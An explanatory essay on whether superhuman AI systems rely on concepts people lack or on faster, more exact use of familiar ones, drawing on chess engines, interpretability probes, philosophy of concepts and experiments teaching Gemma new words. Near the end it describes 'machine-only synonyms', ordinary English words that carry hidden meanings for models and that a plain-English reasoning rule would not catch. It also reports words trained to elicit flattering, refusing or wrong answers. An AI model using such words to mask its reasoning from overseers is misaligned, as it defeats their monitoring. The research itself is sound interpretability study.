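# Whether superhuman performance comes from new concepts or from better use of familiar ones

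## What the question asks

Computers have outplayed the best human chess players since about 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. There are two possible explanations. A program might win because its choices depend on some pattern in the position that no grandmaster has identified. Or it might win by applying the ideas in any good chess manual (counting the pieces, keeping the king safe, controlling the centre) to millions of future positions without error. Programs of either kind could beat the same opponents by the same margin, so game results alone cannot show which explanation is right.

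Better use of familiar concepts fits the early chess programs well. They relied on human chess knowledge, and *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) attributes their superhuman strength to computing power, which let them examine vastly more variations than a person can. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind revealed in 2017, is harder to classify. It learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and after less than a day of training it decisively beat Stockfish, the reigning computer champion. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) notes that AlphaZero discovered openings that people have played for hundreds of years. Its network also tracks quantities that people compute, such as the balance of material, along with many more that nobody can interpret. Someone who thinks AlphaZero has its own concepts will cite those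 uninterpreted quantities, but a sceptic will cite the familiar openings and add that an uninterpreted quantity may still be a familiar concept in a form that is hard to recognise.

Wherever an AI system beats people, the same disagreement arises about why. A concept here is a way of sorting situations that a person or system uses to predict or decide, such as "passed pawn", "benign tumour" or "prime number". The human vocabulary of a field is the concepts that competent people in it now have and can state, plus short combinations of them. According to the new-concept view, superhuman performance comes mainly from concepts missing from that vocabulary. According to the better-use view, it comes mainly from using the vocabulary faster, more broadly, more exactly or for longer than people can.

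*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) attributes a version of the new-concept view to Chris Olah, a researcher who studies the insides of neural networks. In his view, weak networks lack the capacity to form the concepts they need and use confused ones instead, so their concepts become clearer as they improve. Somewhere around human level, he thought, networks start to use concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien". Olah's evidence was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, is easier to interpret than its weaker predecessor AlexNet. This supports the claim that concepts become clearer as networks improve, but the turn towards alien concepts was a guess.

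On the other side, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, ask whether models that learn mostly from human writing can get beyond the concepts in it, or whether they surpass people through speed and memory alone. They call the possible limit the abstraction barrier and credit the hypothesis to one of them, Alexander Lerchner. They think it highly improbable that a modern model could reason its way to general relativity if its training text were as plentiful as today's but contained only science from before Newton. That seems right, but a person with only the same texts would have failed too. Physicists needed more than two centuries of measurement and argument to get from Newton to Einstein, so the example may illustrate the need for experiments more than a limit of machines. The hypothesis also doesn't cover AlphaZero, which learned without human games.

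Both views are claims about degree, which is why each includes the word "mainly". AlphaZero's network tracks material, as any beginner does, and both views allow that it may track other things as well. The balance could also differ between domains. In chess, a program can work out the consequences of a move exactly, so looking further ahead can make up for crude ideas. Reading a medical scan involves no future moves to search, so a program that does it better than radiologists must be picking up something they miss or weighing what they see more reliably.

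Some papers divide the possibilities differently, which makes their evidence easy to misread. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025, journal version) lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not possess. It groups the last two as "superhuman knowledge", written M−H, or what machines know minus what humans know. But a new way of reasoning with familiar ideas belongs to the better-use view, so finding something in M−H does not settle the question until one knows which of the two kinds it is. A surprising strategy does not settle it either. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, includes an AI system that completely abandoned its home territory in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation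 and conquest. Experts found the strategy strange, yet anyone who knows the rules can understand a description of it. That does not show whether the system needed unfamiliar concepts to choose it.

### Superhuman compared with whom

"Superhuman" needs a comparison, and researchers have used very different ones. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing an AI system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and rating it by the share of them it outperforms. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good set a much higher bar, defining a superintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "any man however clever" (quoted in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, 2024). Genewein and colleagues set the bar higher still, requiring a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated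 experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

Even within one game, how good a player is judged to be depends on the comparison. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, ask whether Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player in history, is good at chess. He clearly is compared with other people, but not compared with the best computers. The "Levels of AGI" scale, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, compares systems with skilled adults. Its top level is for systems that outperform every human, and it includes Stockfish and AlphaZero. Deep Blue is one level down, at the 99th percentile or above, even though it beat the world champion.

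The choice of opponent also affects which explanation looks plausible. A simple chess program with a few standard endgame ideas will beat an average adult who knows the rules, partly through concepts the adult lacks. Every club player has those concepts, so the win doesn't support the new-concept view, which is about what the whole field lacks. Against the best single expert, a program might win through breadth, since no one person knows everything that specialists know between them. Pooling all the experts removes most of that advantage and leaves some mixture of speed, exactness and new concepts. Giving the experts more time reduces the part that speed can explain. A gap that remains against a whole field with years to think is the best candidate for a conceptual one, although steadier judgement could still account for some of it.

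The comparison also depends on what tools the people may use. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* offers a bet that AlphaZero would win 100 games before its human opponents won one, provided the humans do not spend 90 of those games playing AlphaZero against itself and copying its moves. Genewein and colleagues similarly limit their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010, so that the experts cannot build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

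### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

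Speed superintelligence fits the better-use view most closely, because it means having the same thoughts in less time. Collective superintelligence fits that view too, because its gains come from dividing up a task and applying more knowledge to it. Quality superintelligence is closest to the new-concept view, though the match is loose. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, describes it as the ability to carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, by analogy with the gap between humans and other animals. But a mind that weighed familiar considerations far better than any person might also count as qualitatively smarter, and it would need no new concepts.

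Bostrom also argued that the three forms differ in what they do well directly, but that each could eventually produce the others. A fast enough mind could do several centuries of science in a month and develop concepts nobody had before. Its speed would explain how it got those concepts, but its later successes would depend on the concepts themselves. The two views are about what a system relies on when it performs the task, not how it acquired its concepts.

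### Features, probes, search and Elo ratings

Much of the evidence comes from neural networks that play games. A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the one before. A chess network such as AlphaZero's takes in the board as a list of numbers and outputs a set of promising moves and an estimate of who is winning. The numbers in the intermediate lists are the network's internal features. Nobody assigns them a meaning. Training adjusts the network's calculations, and therefore its features, to improve the outputs.

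Each intermediate list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in that space, so a position shows the concept more strongly the further its point lies along that direction. They admit that this is a strong assumption and that they may miss concepts the network encodes differently.

A probe is a simple model that predicts a chosen concept from a network's features. To test for king safety, a researcher scores a set of positions for king safety, runs them through the network and records the features. She then fits a simple formula that predicts the scores from the features and tests it on new positions. If the predictions are good, the features contain information about king safety in an accessible form. McGrath and colleagues (2022) recovered many human chess concepts this way in *Acquisition of chess knowledge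 in AlphaZero*. A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the concept when it picks a move. Probes can also test only for concepts that somebody has already thought to label, so they are good for finding concepts that machines share with people but poor for finding ones that people lack.

Search means examining possible sequences of moves and replies before choosing a move. With about thirty legal moves in a typical position, two moves by each side make some 800,000 sequences. Even strong engines therefore examine only a small share of the possibilities, and AlphaZero's network steers its search towards moves that look promising. The program must still evaluate the position at the end of each sequence it examines, and that evaluation depends on whatever concepts the program has. Search and concepts can partly substitute for each other. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and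 Security* (2025) cites work by Jones in which AlphaZero-style programs smoothly traded training for search during play without losing strength. A program's overall strength is thus a poor guide to how much of it comes from what the network has learned.

Researchers measure that strength in Elo points. The scale, which takes its name from Arpad Elo, turns a difference in rating into an expected score. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), from the international chess federation, gives the formula for player A against player B:

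$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 100 points raises the expected score to about 64%, a lead of 200 to about 76%, and a lead of 400 to about 91%, or ten to one. A player with a 200-point lead might win 60 games out of 100, draw 32 and lose 8. Each further hundred points adds less to the score, and ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* notes that even a lead of 500 or 600 does not guarantee a win. The formula's predictions can drift away from real results. FIDE found that they had, and compressed its ratings in March 2024 to bring the two back into line. The scale is useful here because it can measure how much each ingredient adds to a program's strength. For example, the contribution of search can be measured by how many points a program loses when it plays with its network alone.

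### Why the answer matters

People who want to check what an AI system is doing may ask it to reason only in concepts they understand, but this restriction may reduce its performance. If superhuman gains come mainly from new concepts, the loss will grow as systems improve, because the restriction will exclude more of what makes them good, and developers will have a growing incentive to drop it. If the gains come mainly from better use of familiar concepts, a restricted system keeps its speed, memory and search, so the loss may stay small even when the system is far ahead of any person. New concepts that people can learn would fall in between, since the loss would last only until somebody taught them. Checking could be difficult even if the loss were small. Olah thought that people could in principle translate a neural network into code they understand, but Hubinger reports that Olah warned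 the code might be as long as the entire Linux kernel, which has millions of lines.

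## What would make a concept new

It is hard to say when a concept is new, because a definition in familiar terms is still a definition, however long it is. A chess position consists of the pieces on 64 squares and a few extra facts, such as whose turn it is and who may still castle. Everything a chess program works out about a position is therefore a function of facts that beginners know. Someone could define any of the program's features by listing every position in which it is active, so if a definition can be any length, no chess program has ever used a new concept.

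The opposite standard, that a concept is new whenever people have no word for it, also fails because it would make almost everything new. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give the example of the exact placement of the chairs at one person's table. No language has a word for that placement, but a robot that tracks it has not gone beyond human thought.

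A useful test must therefore measure how long a concept's definition is and how much work it takes to apply. A million chess positions can be sorted into two groups in $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ ways, but any language has fewer than $2^{1{,}001}$ definitions that fit into 1,000 bits (binary digits). Nearly all ways of sorting the positions therefore have no definition anywhere near that short. Most of these are also useless for choosing a move. The new-concept view requires only that a few of them be useful, and counting cannot show whether any are.

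### Four grades

Some concepts have no name but can be defined briefly. People were reading bad news on their phones late into the night before anyone coined the word "doomscrolling", and one sentence would have explained the concept to them. It was already part of the human vocabulary because it was a short combination of familiar concepts.

Other concepts are expressible, but their definitions are too long to help a person. For example, a large neural network's calculations exactly define a typical feature of the network, and anyone with a copy of the network has that definition. Hewitt and colleagues point out that researchers do not regard having the definition as understanding the network.

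People can learn some concepts from examples without being able to state them. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of a face, which a person can pick out among thousands without being able to say how. Radiologists, wine tasters and chess players act on similar distinctions. People can learn some machine concepts this way too. Four top grandmasters picked up some of AlphaZero's concepts by studying its moves.

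Finally, a concept may be beyond human learning or perception. A standard example is the adversarial image, altered so slightly that people see no difference but a network classifies it differently. Hewitt and colleagues expect that people will never be able to reason about what the network responds to. However, the limits of perception depend on equipment. People cannot see the ultraviolet markings that guide bees to nectar, but they learned about them with suitable cameras. Anyone who claims that a concept is out of reach therefore has to say which instruments people may use.

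Polanyi's point also affects how to test for new concepts. A grandmaster who dislikes a position but cannot say why is using a distinction that the human vocabulary lacks. If a chess program makes the same distinction, comparing the program with chess books would make the concept look new, even though strong players already use it. To detect this, a researcher would have to ask grandmasters to sort positions and compare their sorting with the program's.

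A short definition can also be useless in practice. "White can force a win" takes five words, and every player understands it, but in most positions nobody can tell whether it is true because there are far too many continuations to check. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) discusses the physicist Charles Bennett's measure of this difficulty, "depth", which is roughly the amount of computation needed to get from a short description to the thing it describes. Bennett thought of it as the "mathematical work" that goes into building a structure. A network that can quickly identify which side is winning applies a familiar but deep concept with little computation. The distinctions it uses to do this may or may not be familiar.

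### Definitions and their length

Logicians have an exact notion of definability. A concept $C$ is explicitly definable in a vocabulary if some formula $\varphi$, which uses only terms from that vocabulary, picks out exactly the same cases:

$$\forall x\,\big(C(x) \leftrightarrow \varphi(x)\big)$$

"Prime", for instance, is definable from multiplication and the number 1. In 1953 the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved that in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", if the old terms of a theory completely determine where a new term applies, then the new term can be explicitly defined from them. His theorem gives no useful limit on the length of that definition, which is the problem of the 64 squares in general form.

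To bring in length, one can measure the shortest description of a thing in a given language, in bits. When the language is a general-purpose programming language, the result is the thing's Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, use description length to say when a new concept earns its place. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the old language, $\pi$ the new concept, $\mathcal{L}'$ the language with $\pi$ added, and $F$ a family of tasks. Write $L^{B}(f)$ for the length of the shortest solution to task $f$ that a system can find within a search budget $B$. Their first condition is

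$$L_{\mathcal{L}}(\pi) + \sum_{f \in F} L^{B}_{\mathcal{L}'}(f) \;<\; \sum_{f \in F} L^{B}_{\mathcal{L}}(f)$$

Defining the concept once and then using it must take fewer bits overall than doing without it. Suppose it takes 200 bits to define a fork (one piece attacking two others at once) and 10 bits to use the word. Across 30 puzzles that each involve one fork, expressing the idea takes 200 + 300 = 500 bits with the word and 6,000 without it. For a single puzzle, it takes 210 bits with the word and 200 without it, so the word isn't worth having.

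Cao and Yang's second condition is that some tasks that could not be solved within the budget become solvable. A concept can meet this condition even if it can be defined in the old language, because a system with limited time might never have combined the parts of the definition. This slightly blurs the line between the two views, since a convenient abbreviation can make new results possible. If the full definition is short, though, the concept belongs to the human vocabulary, and the gain counts as better use of familiar concepts. Cao and Yang think that current models get most of their concepts from their training data and rarely form new ones. This is close to the abstraction barrier, and AlphaZero is again the exception.

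How long might a definition have to be? Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a lower limit for explanations that reproduce an AI system's behaviour completely. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the correct output, $Q(Y \mid X)$ the probability that the system gives to that output, and $C(Y \mid X)$ the length of the shortest program that produces $Y$ from $X$. Then, apart from small terms,

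$$\text{length of explanation} + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 Q(Y \mid X)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[C(Y \mid X)\big]$$

A complete explanation of a system is enough to reconstruct it, and the system's predictions then shorten the description of the output. If outputs need a long description without the system's predictions but a short one with them, the explanation must contain the missing information. For example, if a typical correct output takes a million bits to describe and the system's predictions leave 100,000 bits of uncertainty, the explanation needs about 900,000 bits, or nearly 20,000 words of plain text.

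This theorem is relevant to systems that produce images or long documents, but almost irrelevant to games. One can always describe an output by copying it out, so the limit can never be much longer than a typical output, and a chess move takes only a few bits. The theorem also concerns a system's whole behaviour, and a system with an enormous complete description could still rely on individually simple concepts.

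### Gowers's measure: hints for experts

Description length treats the reader as a computer that knows nothing beyond the language. The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests a measure that accounts for what experts know in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, which he wrote with Alon, Bloom and six others in May 2026, after an OpenAI model had settled that famous problem in geometry. The measure came from discussions with three colleagues and is called "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". It defines the difficulty of a proof as the length of the shortest string of bits that would give experts enough hints to reconstruct it.

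Gowers saw at once that this needs adjusting. An expert can do without a hint of $k$ bits by trying all $2^k$ possible hints of that length. He therefore proposed something like $2^k + t$, where $t$ is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof once the right hint is available. An invented example shows how the two parts trade off. Suppose that trying out a hint takes an hour, and that longer hints save the expert more and more work:

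| Hint length $k$ (bits) | Reconstruction time $t$ (hours) | $2^k + t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,001 |
| 5 | 900 | 932 |
| 10 | 40 | 1,064 |
| 12 | 30 | 4,126 |

The five-bit hint gives the lowest total, 932. The twelve-bit hint leaves the expert the least to do, but nobody would guess it quickly.

One of the objections Gowers himself raised is that the formula leaves out the time it takes to explore the possible hints. In the example, an expert might need the full 900 hours to find out that a five-bit hint leads nowhere. Testing all 32 hints could then take 28,800 hours, far longer than the 5,000 hours needed without a hint. He thought one could adjust for this.

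Another objection is that some short hints are very surprising. Gowers imagines a "hint book" that gives the most useful general hints the shortest codes. "Look for a counterexample" might take one bit, with "look for a proof" as the alternative. But when Gowers thought about the unit distance problem himself, it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. For someone that confident in the conjecture, the hint carries more than one bit. Surprise is usually measured as $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the expert gave to the hint being right. At 5%, "look for a counterexample" would carry about 4.3 bits. Gowers also admits that the right set of hints depends on how motivated the expert is and on what counts as a routine exercise, which nobody has defined precisely.

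The measure for proofs also applies to concepts if the hint is a definition or a set of examples, and $t$ is the time until an expert applies the concept correctly. For doomscrolling, the hint's length $k$ and the time $t$ are both small. A network feature with an enormous definition has a very large $k$, unless a shorter set of examples can teach it. For a concept that humans cannot learn, $t$ is infinite for every hint.

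A concept can be easy to define in familiar terms but hard to find. A vocabulary of 1,000 concepts yields about 166 million combinations of three. Each takes only three words to state, but a hint that picks out the one that matters needs about 27 bits. A computer could easily try them all, which no person could do. A machine could therefore discover a great deal that no expert knows, even if it used only familiar human concepts.

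Gowers wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) in August, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. He said he would be convinced that an idea was really new if the proof surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method utterly different from anything he had thought of trying. He added that such judgements are difficult, because an idea that looks original may be in a model's training data.

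Das and Banerjee (2026) developed a related measure that a computer can calculate in *Proof Perplexity*. They took a proof by Anthropic's model Claude about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, divided it into 2,399 steps, and gave each step two scores. One score measured how easily an automated prover could rebuild the step from Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. The other measured how closely the step's structure resembled the library's contents. They used the lower score for each step. By this measure, about 96% of the proof, weighted by step size, was highly surprising.

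Much of that figure comes from gaps in the library. One of the steps with the highest possible surprise was an inequality that John von Neumann proved in 1937 but nobody had yet added to Mathlib. Das and Banerjee therefore warn that their figure measures how much of a proof the library cannot supply, not how many new ideas the proof contains. Comparing a chess program with a short list of textbook terms carries the same risk, because any concept missing from the list will look new.

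### Whether people can learn concepts that are not built from old ones

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a basic concept, meaning one that isn't built from simpler concepts. He took concepts to be symbols in an internal language of thought, a version of the view that concepts are mental representations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the default position in cognitive science. In his argument, as Niyogi and Snedeker (2005) present it, learning a concept means forming a hypothesis and testing it. A child guesses what "dog" applies to and checks the guess against examples. The child must frame that guess in concepts it already has, so if "dog" is a basic concept, the child would already need the concept of a dog to make the right guess. Fodor added that philosophers and linguists had failed to break down most word meanings into simpler ones, and concluded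 that most of our concepts are innate, including the concept of a car. In 2008 he also denied that people learn complex concepts.

In *Precis of the origin of concepts* (2011), the psychologist Susan Carey accepts Fodor's premise that nobody can express the meanings of "cause", "good", "seven", "gold" or "dog" in terms of what the senses deliver. But she thinks people can acquire such concepts through a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. According to *The effects of testing the relationships among relational concepts*, the learner begins with an empty label, such as a word without a meaning. She learns how it relates to other labels, several of which may also be empty. Then, by analogy, she recognises concrete situations that fit the label, and these give it content.

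Carey's main example is number. Small children can recite "one, two, three, four" long before they know what the words mean. According to *How to grow a self*, they usually begin to understand "one" between 24 and 30 months, followed by "two" and "three". Eventually a child notices that each step along the list means one more object, and then she understands all the number words she can count to. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* adds that children seem to arrive at the idea of an endless line of numbers from the same small beginnings.

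A defender of Fodor can reply that a child who notices the "one more" pattern must already have the concept of one more. Computer models of learning are built on a similar assumption. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* describes a program that learns handwritten characters by assembling them from built-in strokes, so every character it learns is a new arrangement of parts it already had. Fodor and Carey may partly be answering different questions. Fodor asks what a mind could express given unlimited time and memory, while Carey asks what a child can actually think and do. On Fodor's question, "seven" may never be new to anyone, just as no chess feature is new if it only has to be definable in terms of the 64 squares, however long the definition.

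Fodor's argument is also harder to apply to neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, none of which involves forming a hypothesis from existing symbols. The network's design does limit what it can compute, so a follower of Fodor could say that training only selects from concepts that were already available. But in that sense a network with random weights already "has" every concept it could learn, which doesn't help us compare it with a person.

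If Carey's theory is right, people may be able to learn a machine's concept that nobody can define briefly, by starting with a bare label and filling in its meaning. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It introduces a chess player to a concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles slightly beyond the player's ability, and answers questions until the player can use the concept. Nobody has built this tutor, but learning from it would be much like learning to count in Carey's account.

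### "Grue" and untranslatable schemes

A brief definition does not make a concept natural. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen date, say 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that emeralds first examined in 2051 will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

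Goodman argued that the case for rejecting "grue" because its definition is longer and mentions a date depends on the language one starts from. Let "bleen" be the reverse of "grue", meaning blue if someone examines the thing before 2050 and otherwise green. For people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the complicated word, because it means "grue if someone examines it before 2050, otherwise bleen". Description length therefore shows only how far a concept is from a particular vocabulary, not whether it is natural in itself. That is enough here, because the question is how far a concept is from the human vocabulary.

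Goodman thought that people prefer "green" because they have long used it in predictions that came true. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about whether the world itself also favours it. Either way, anyone can define "grue" in a sentence, but nobody would think of using it. A machine that relied on similar combinations would be very hard to predict, even if people could put every one of its concepts into words.

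The philosopher Donald Davidson argued against the idea of a completely alien set of concepts in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He held that we can interpret speakers only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true by our standards, and using that assumption to match their words to the world. If much of this matching works, their concepts are not completely alien, and if none of it works, we have no reason to think they have a language or concepts rather than just making noises. Local differences can still exist, but we can recognise them only if we agree with the speakers about most other things.

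Davidson's argument is fairly convincing against a completely alien set of concepts, but it leaves room for the new-concept view, which only requires that humans lack some concepts. It also assumes that translation is the only evidence of a concept. With a chess network, a researcher can also suppress a feature and see whether the network plays worse. If it does, the feature was helping to sort positions for a purpose, whether or not anyone can say what it stands for.

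Thomas Nagel raised a different objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could not understand general relativity, and a philosopher among them who used Davidson's argument to conclude that there are no concepts beyond their understanding would be wrong. Adults could be in the same position about something else. Nagel's example shows that there could be concepts humans cannot learn, but it gives no reason to think that any AI system has them.

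If new concepts appear, they may be concentrated in certain areas. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts little change in ordinary perceptual concepts such as "dog", because the features people already use may be the best way to tell dogs from other things. It predicts many more new concepts in physics and mathematics, where people have repeatedly replaced their own since the ancient Greeks. This is a plausible guess from human history. If it is right, a machine could share most of our vocabulary and still have unfamiliar theories.

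### Teaching a language model a new word

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines form different concepts. They argue that people need neologisms (new words) for the machines' concepts, and machines need them for ours. Their argument doesn't fully support the title, because they concede that any concept may have a description in existing words, though possibly a long and cumbersome one. They object that relying on such descriptions is inconvenient. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This argument supports introducing abbreviations, of the kind that Cao and Yang's first condition measures.

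The paper includes one small attempt to learn a concept from a machine. Hewitt and colleagues had a version of Google's language model Gemma score its own answers, then trained a new word to stand for whatever Gemma scored highly. When they asked for "extremely" good answers in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, modestly higher than the 3.2 it gave when they asked for "extremely not" good ones.

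Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) later ran a larger set of experiments in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added new words, one at a time, to a small version of Gemma. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and they trained only the new word's list, leaving all the model's existing parameters unchanged. Each training example was a question ending with a request such as "Give me a [new word] answer", followed by an answer. The answers for each word had a property in common. For one word, they were all about a single sentence long, and for another, they all flattered the user. Each word had 2,100 examples, none of which described the property.

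The researchers then asked Gemma what the new word meant. Gemma had never been given a definition, but it often produced a recognisable one. For the word that stood for wrong answers, it wrote "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To test such descriptions, the researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini, a stronger model, condense the replies into one description. They then replaced the word with that description and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. They also tested single-word synonyms that Gemma had suggested. The table shows what percentage of the difference between Gemma's normal answers and the training answers each method reproduced. A figure above 100% means that the effect was stronger than in the training answers.

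| Property of the answers | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

These results concern the mildest grade, concepts with a brief definition. The researchers chose all seven properties, and each takes only a few English words to state. The experiments show that a model can often describe what it has learned purely from examples, at least when suitable words exist. They cannot show whether a model could describe a concept that people lack. Gemini may also have contributed to the descriptions by inferring a property from the way Gemma answered the questions.

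In the "like" case, Gemma's description reproduced only 32% of the effect, although "use the word 'like' very often" would have defined the property perfectly. So a concept may have a short explanation even when the model that uses it cannot give one. Polanyi's examples suggest the same is true of people.

Another experiment comes closer to a concept that can be learned only from examples. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than it did to a reference answer. The definition fits in one sentence, but Gemma cannot apply it because it has no access to Gemini's probabilities. Gemma produced such answers 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt and 67% of the time with the trained word. The word was trained on far more than five examples, so the gap may only mean that the concept takes a lot of practice. Nobody tested whether people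 could learn it.

Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for its new single-sentence word. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", the average length of its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini's median reply from 37 sentences to 4, although Gemini had not been trained on the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they have a meaning for the models that people would not guess. A rule that an AI system must reason in plain English would not catch them, because they are ordinary English words.

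## The argument that beating humans requires distinctions they lack

A machine that beats every expert doesn't have to know something that none of them knows, because people know how to do many things that they can't do. Anyone who remembers long multiplication knows how to multiply two 100-digit numbers, but nobody can do it in a second. Much of the appeal of the new-concept view comes from assuming that better performance does require new knowledge. Hewitt and colleagues rely on this assumption when they predict that superhuman machines will widen the gap between human and machine concepts, because "by definition, we do not yet know how to do what we can't". A sound version of the argument exists, but it depends on how close people already come to the best performance that their concepts allow.

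### Olah, Yudkowsky and Sutton

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger describes a curve Olah used to express his view of how easy models are to interpret as they get stronger. The simplest models, such as linear regression (a weighted sum of the inputs), are easy to understand. Stronger networks are harder to interpret while they rely on confused concepts, then become easier up to about human performance. Beyond that they get harder and harder to interpret, as they use "increasingly alien abstractions".

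Olah commented under the post that this was a pretty accurate account of his views. When a reader asked where he would place AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, he replied that he could only speculate without studying it, but that it seemed it must have abstractions that human Go players lack. He hoped that people could understand them with effort, and he expected the effort to grow as systems improved. So by "alien" he meant hard but possible to learn. He added that even ordinary image classifiers have unfamiliar features, and that studying them had taught him a lot about telling dog breeds apart. This shows how easily a familiar concept can look alien, since a dog breeder might have recognised those features at once.

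Hubinger suspected that the curve's final downturn only reflects the limits of an unaided human interpreter, and that people with AI assistance might find strong systems at least as clear as before. The researcher Daniel Filan later questioned the rising part of the curve. He wrote that nobody had worked out how image classifiers construct their apparently human concepts, and that a wide enough search for the images that most activate a given neuron turns up bizarre pictures that don't resemble anything recognizable.

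Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further than Olah. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that an AI system's thoughts are not built from our concepts and that it is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example is GPT-3, a 2020 language model that was far worse than human experts at most things. He therefore expects alien concepts at every level of ability, rather than inferring them from superhuman performance. John Wentworth, who developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, disagrees that AI systems' thoughts are so alien.

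Another of his examples does connect concepts with performance, because people fall short of a result for lack of a concept. If people in the thirteenth century were shown the design of an air conditioner, they could examine every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design exploits laws of physics they didn't know. But Yudkowsky also gives another reason a powerful AI would surprise us, which is that it searches through options we never consider. A system could do that using only familiar concepts.

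The historical evidence comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He argues that AI researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first but then stopped producing gains, and that programs using more computation overtook them. He cites chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If human concepts have held programs back every time, perhaps the strongest programs will always do without them.

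Sutton's cases support that conclusion unevenly. Deep Blue combined human chess knowledge with massive search, so it is a better example of familiar concepts used on a superhuman scale than of new ones. Vision researchers stopped programming edge detectors by hand, but trained networks learn edge detectors themselves, so the concept is still in use. Sutton credits the successes to search and learning. Search can make better use of concepts a program already has, and learning can produce familiar concepts as well as new ones. His advice is about what programmers should build into their programs, which doesn't settle which concepts those programs end up using.

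### Shah's opposite prediction

In August 2019, a few months before Hubinger's post, Rohin Shah predicted that AI systems would become easier to understand as they grew more powerful. Shah was then a doctoral student at Berkeley and later headed AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he said that stronger systems would use "broadly similar features" to the ones people use.

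Shah reasoned that narrow training produces odd concepts. A network that only sorts one collection of images can benefit from features that are useless anywhere else, such as his example of a detector for "lemon tennis balls". A system that must cope with a wide range of situations has less use for such features and more use for concepts of objects, causes, three-dimensional space and deception, which help to predict almost anything.

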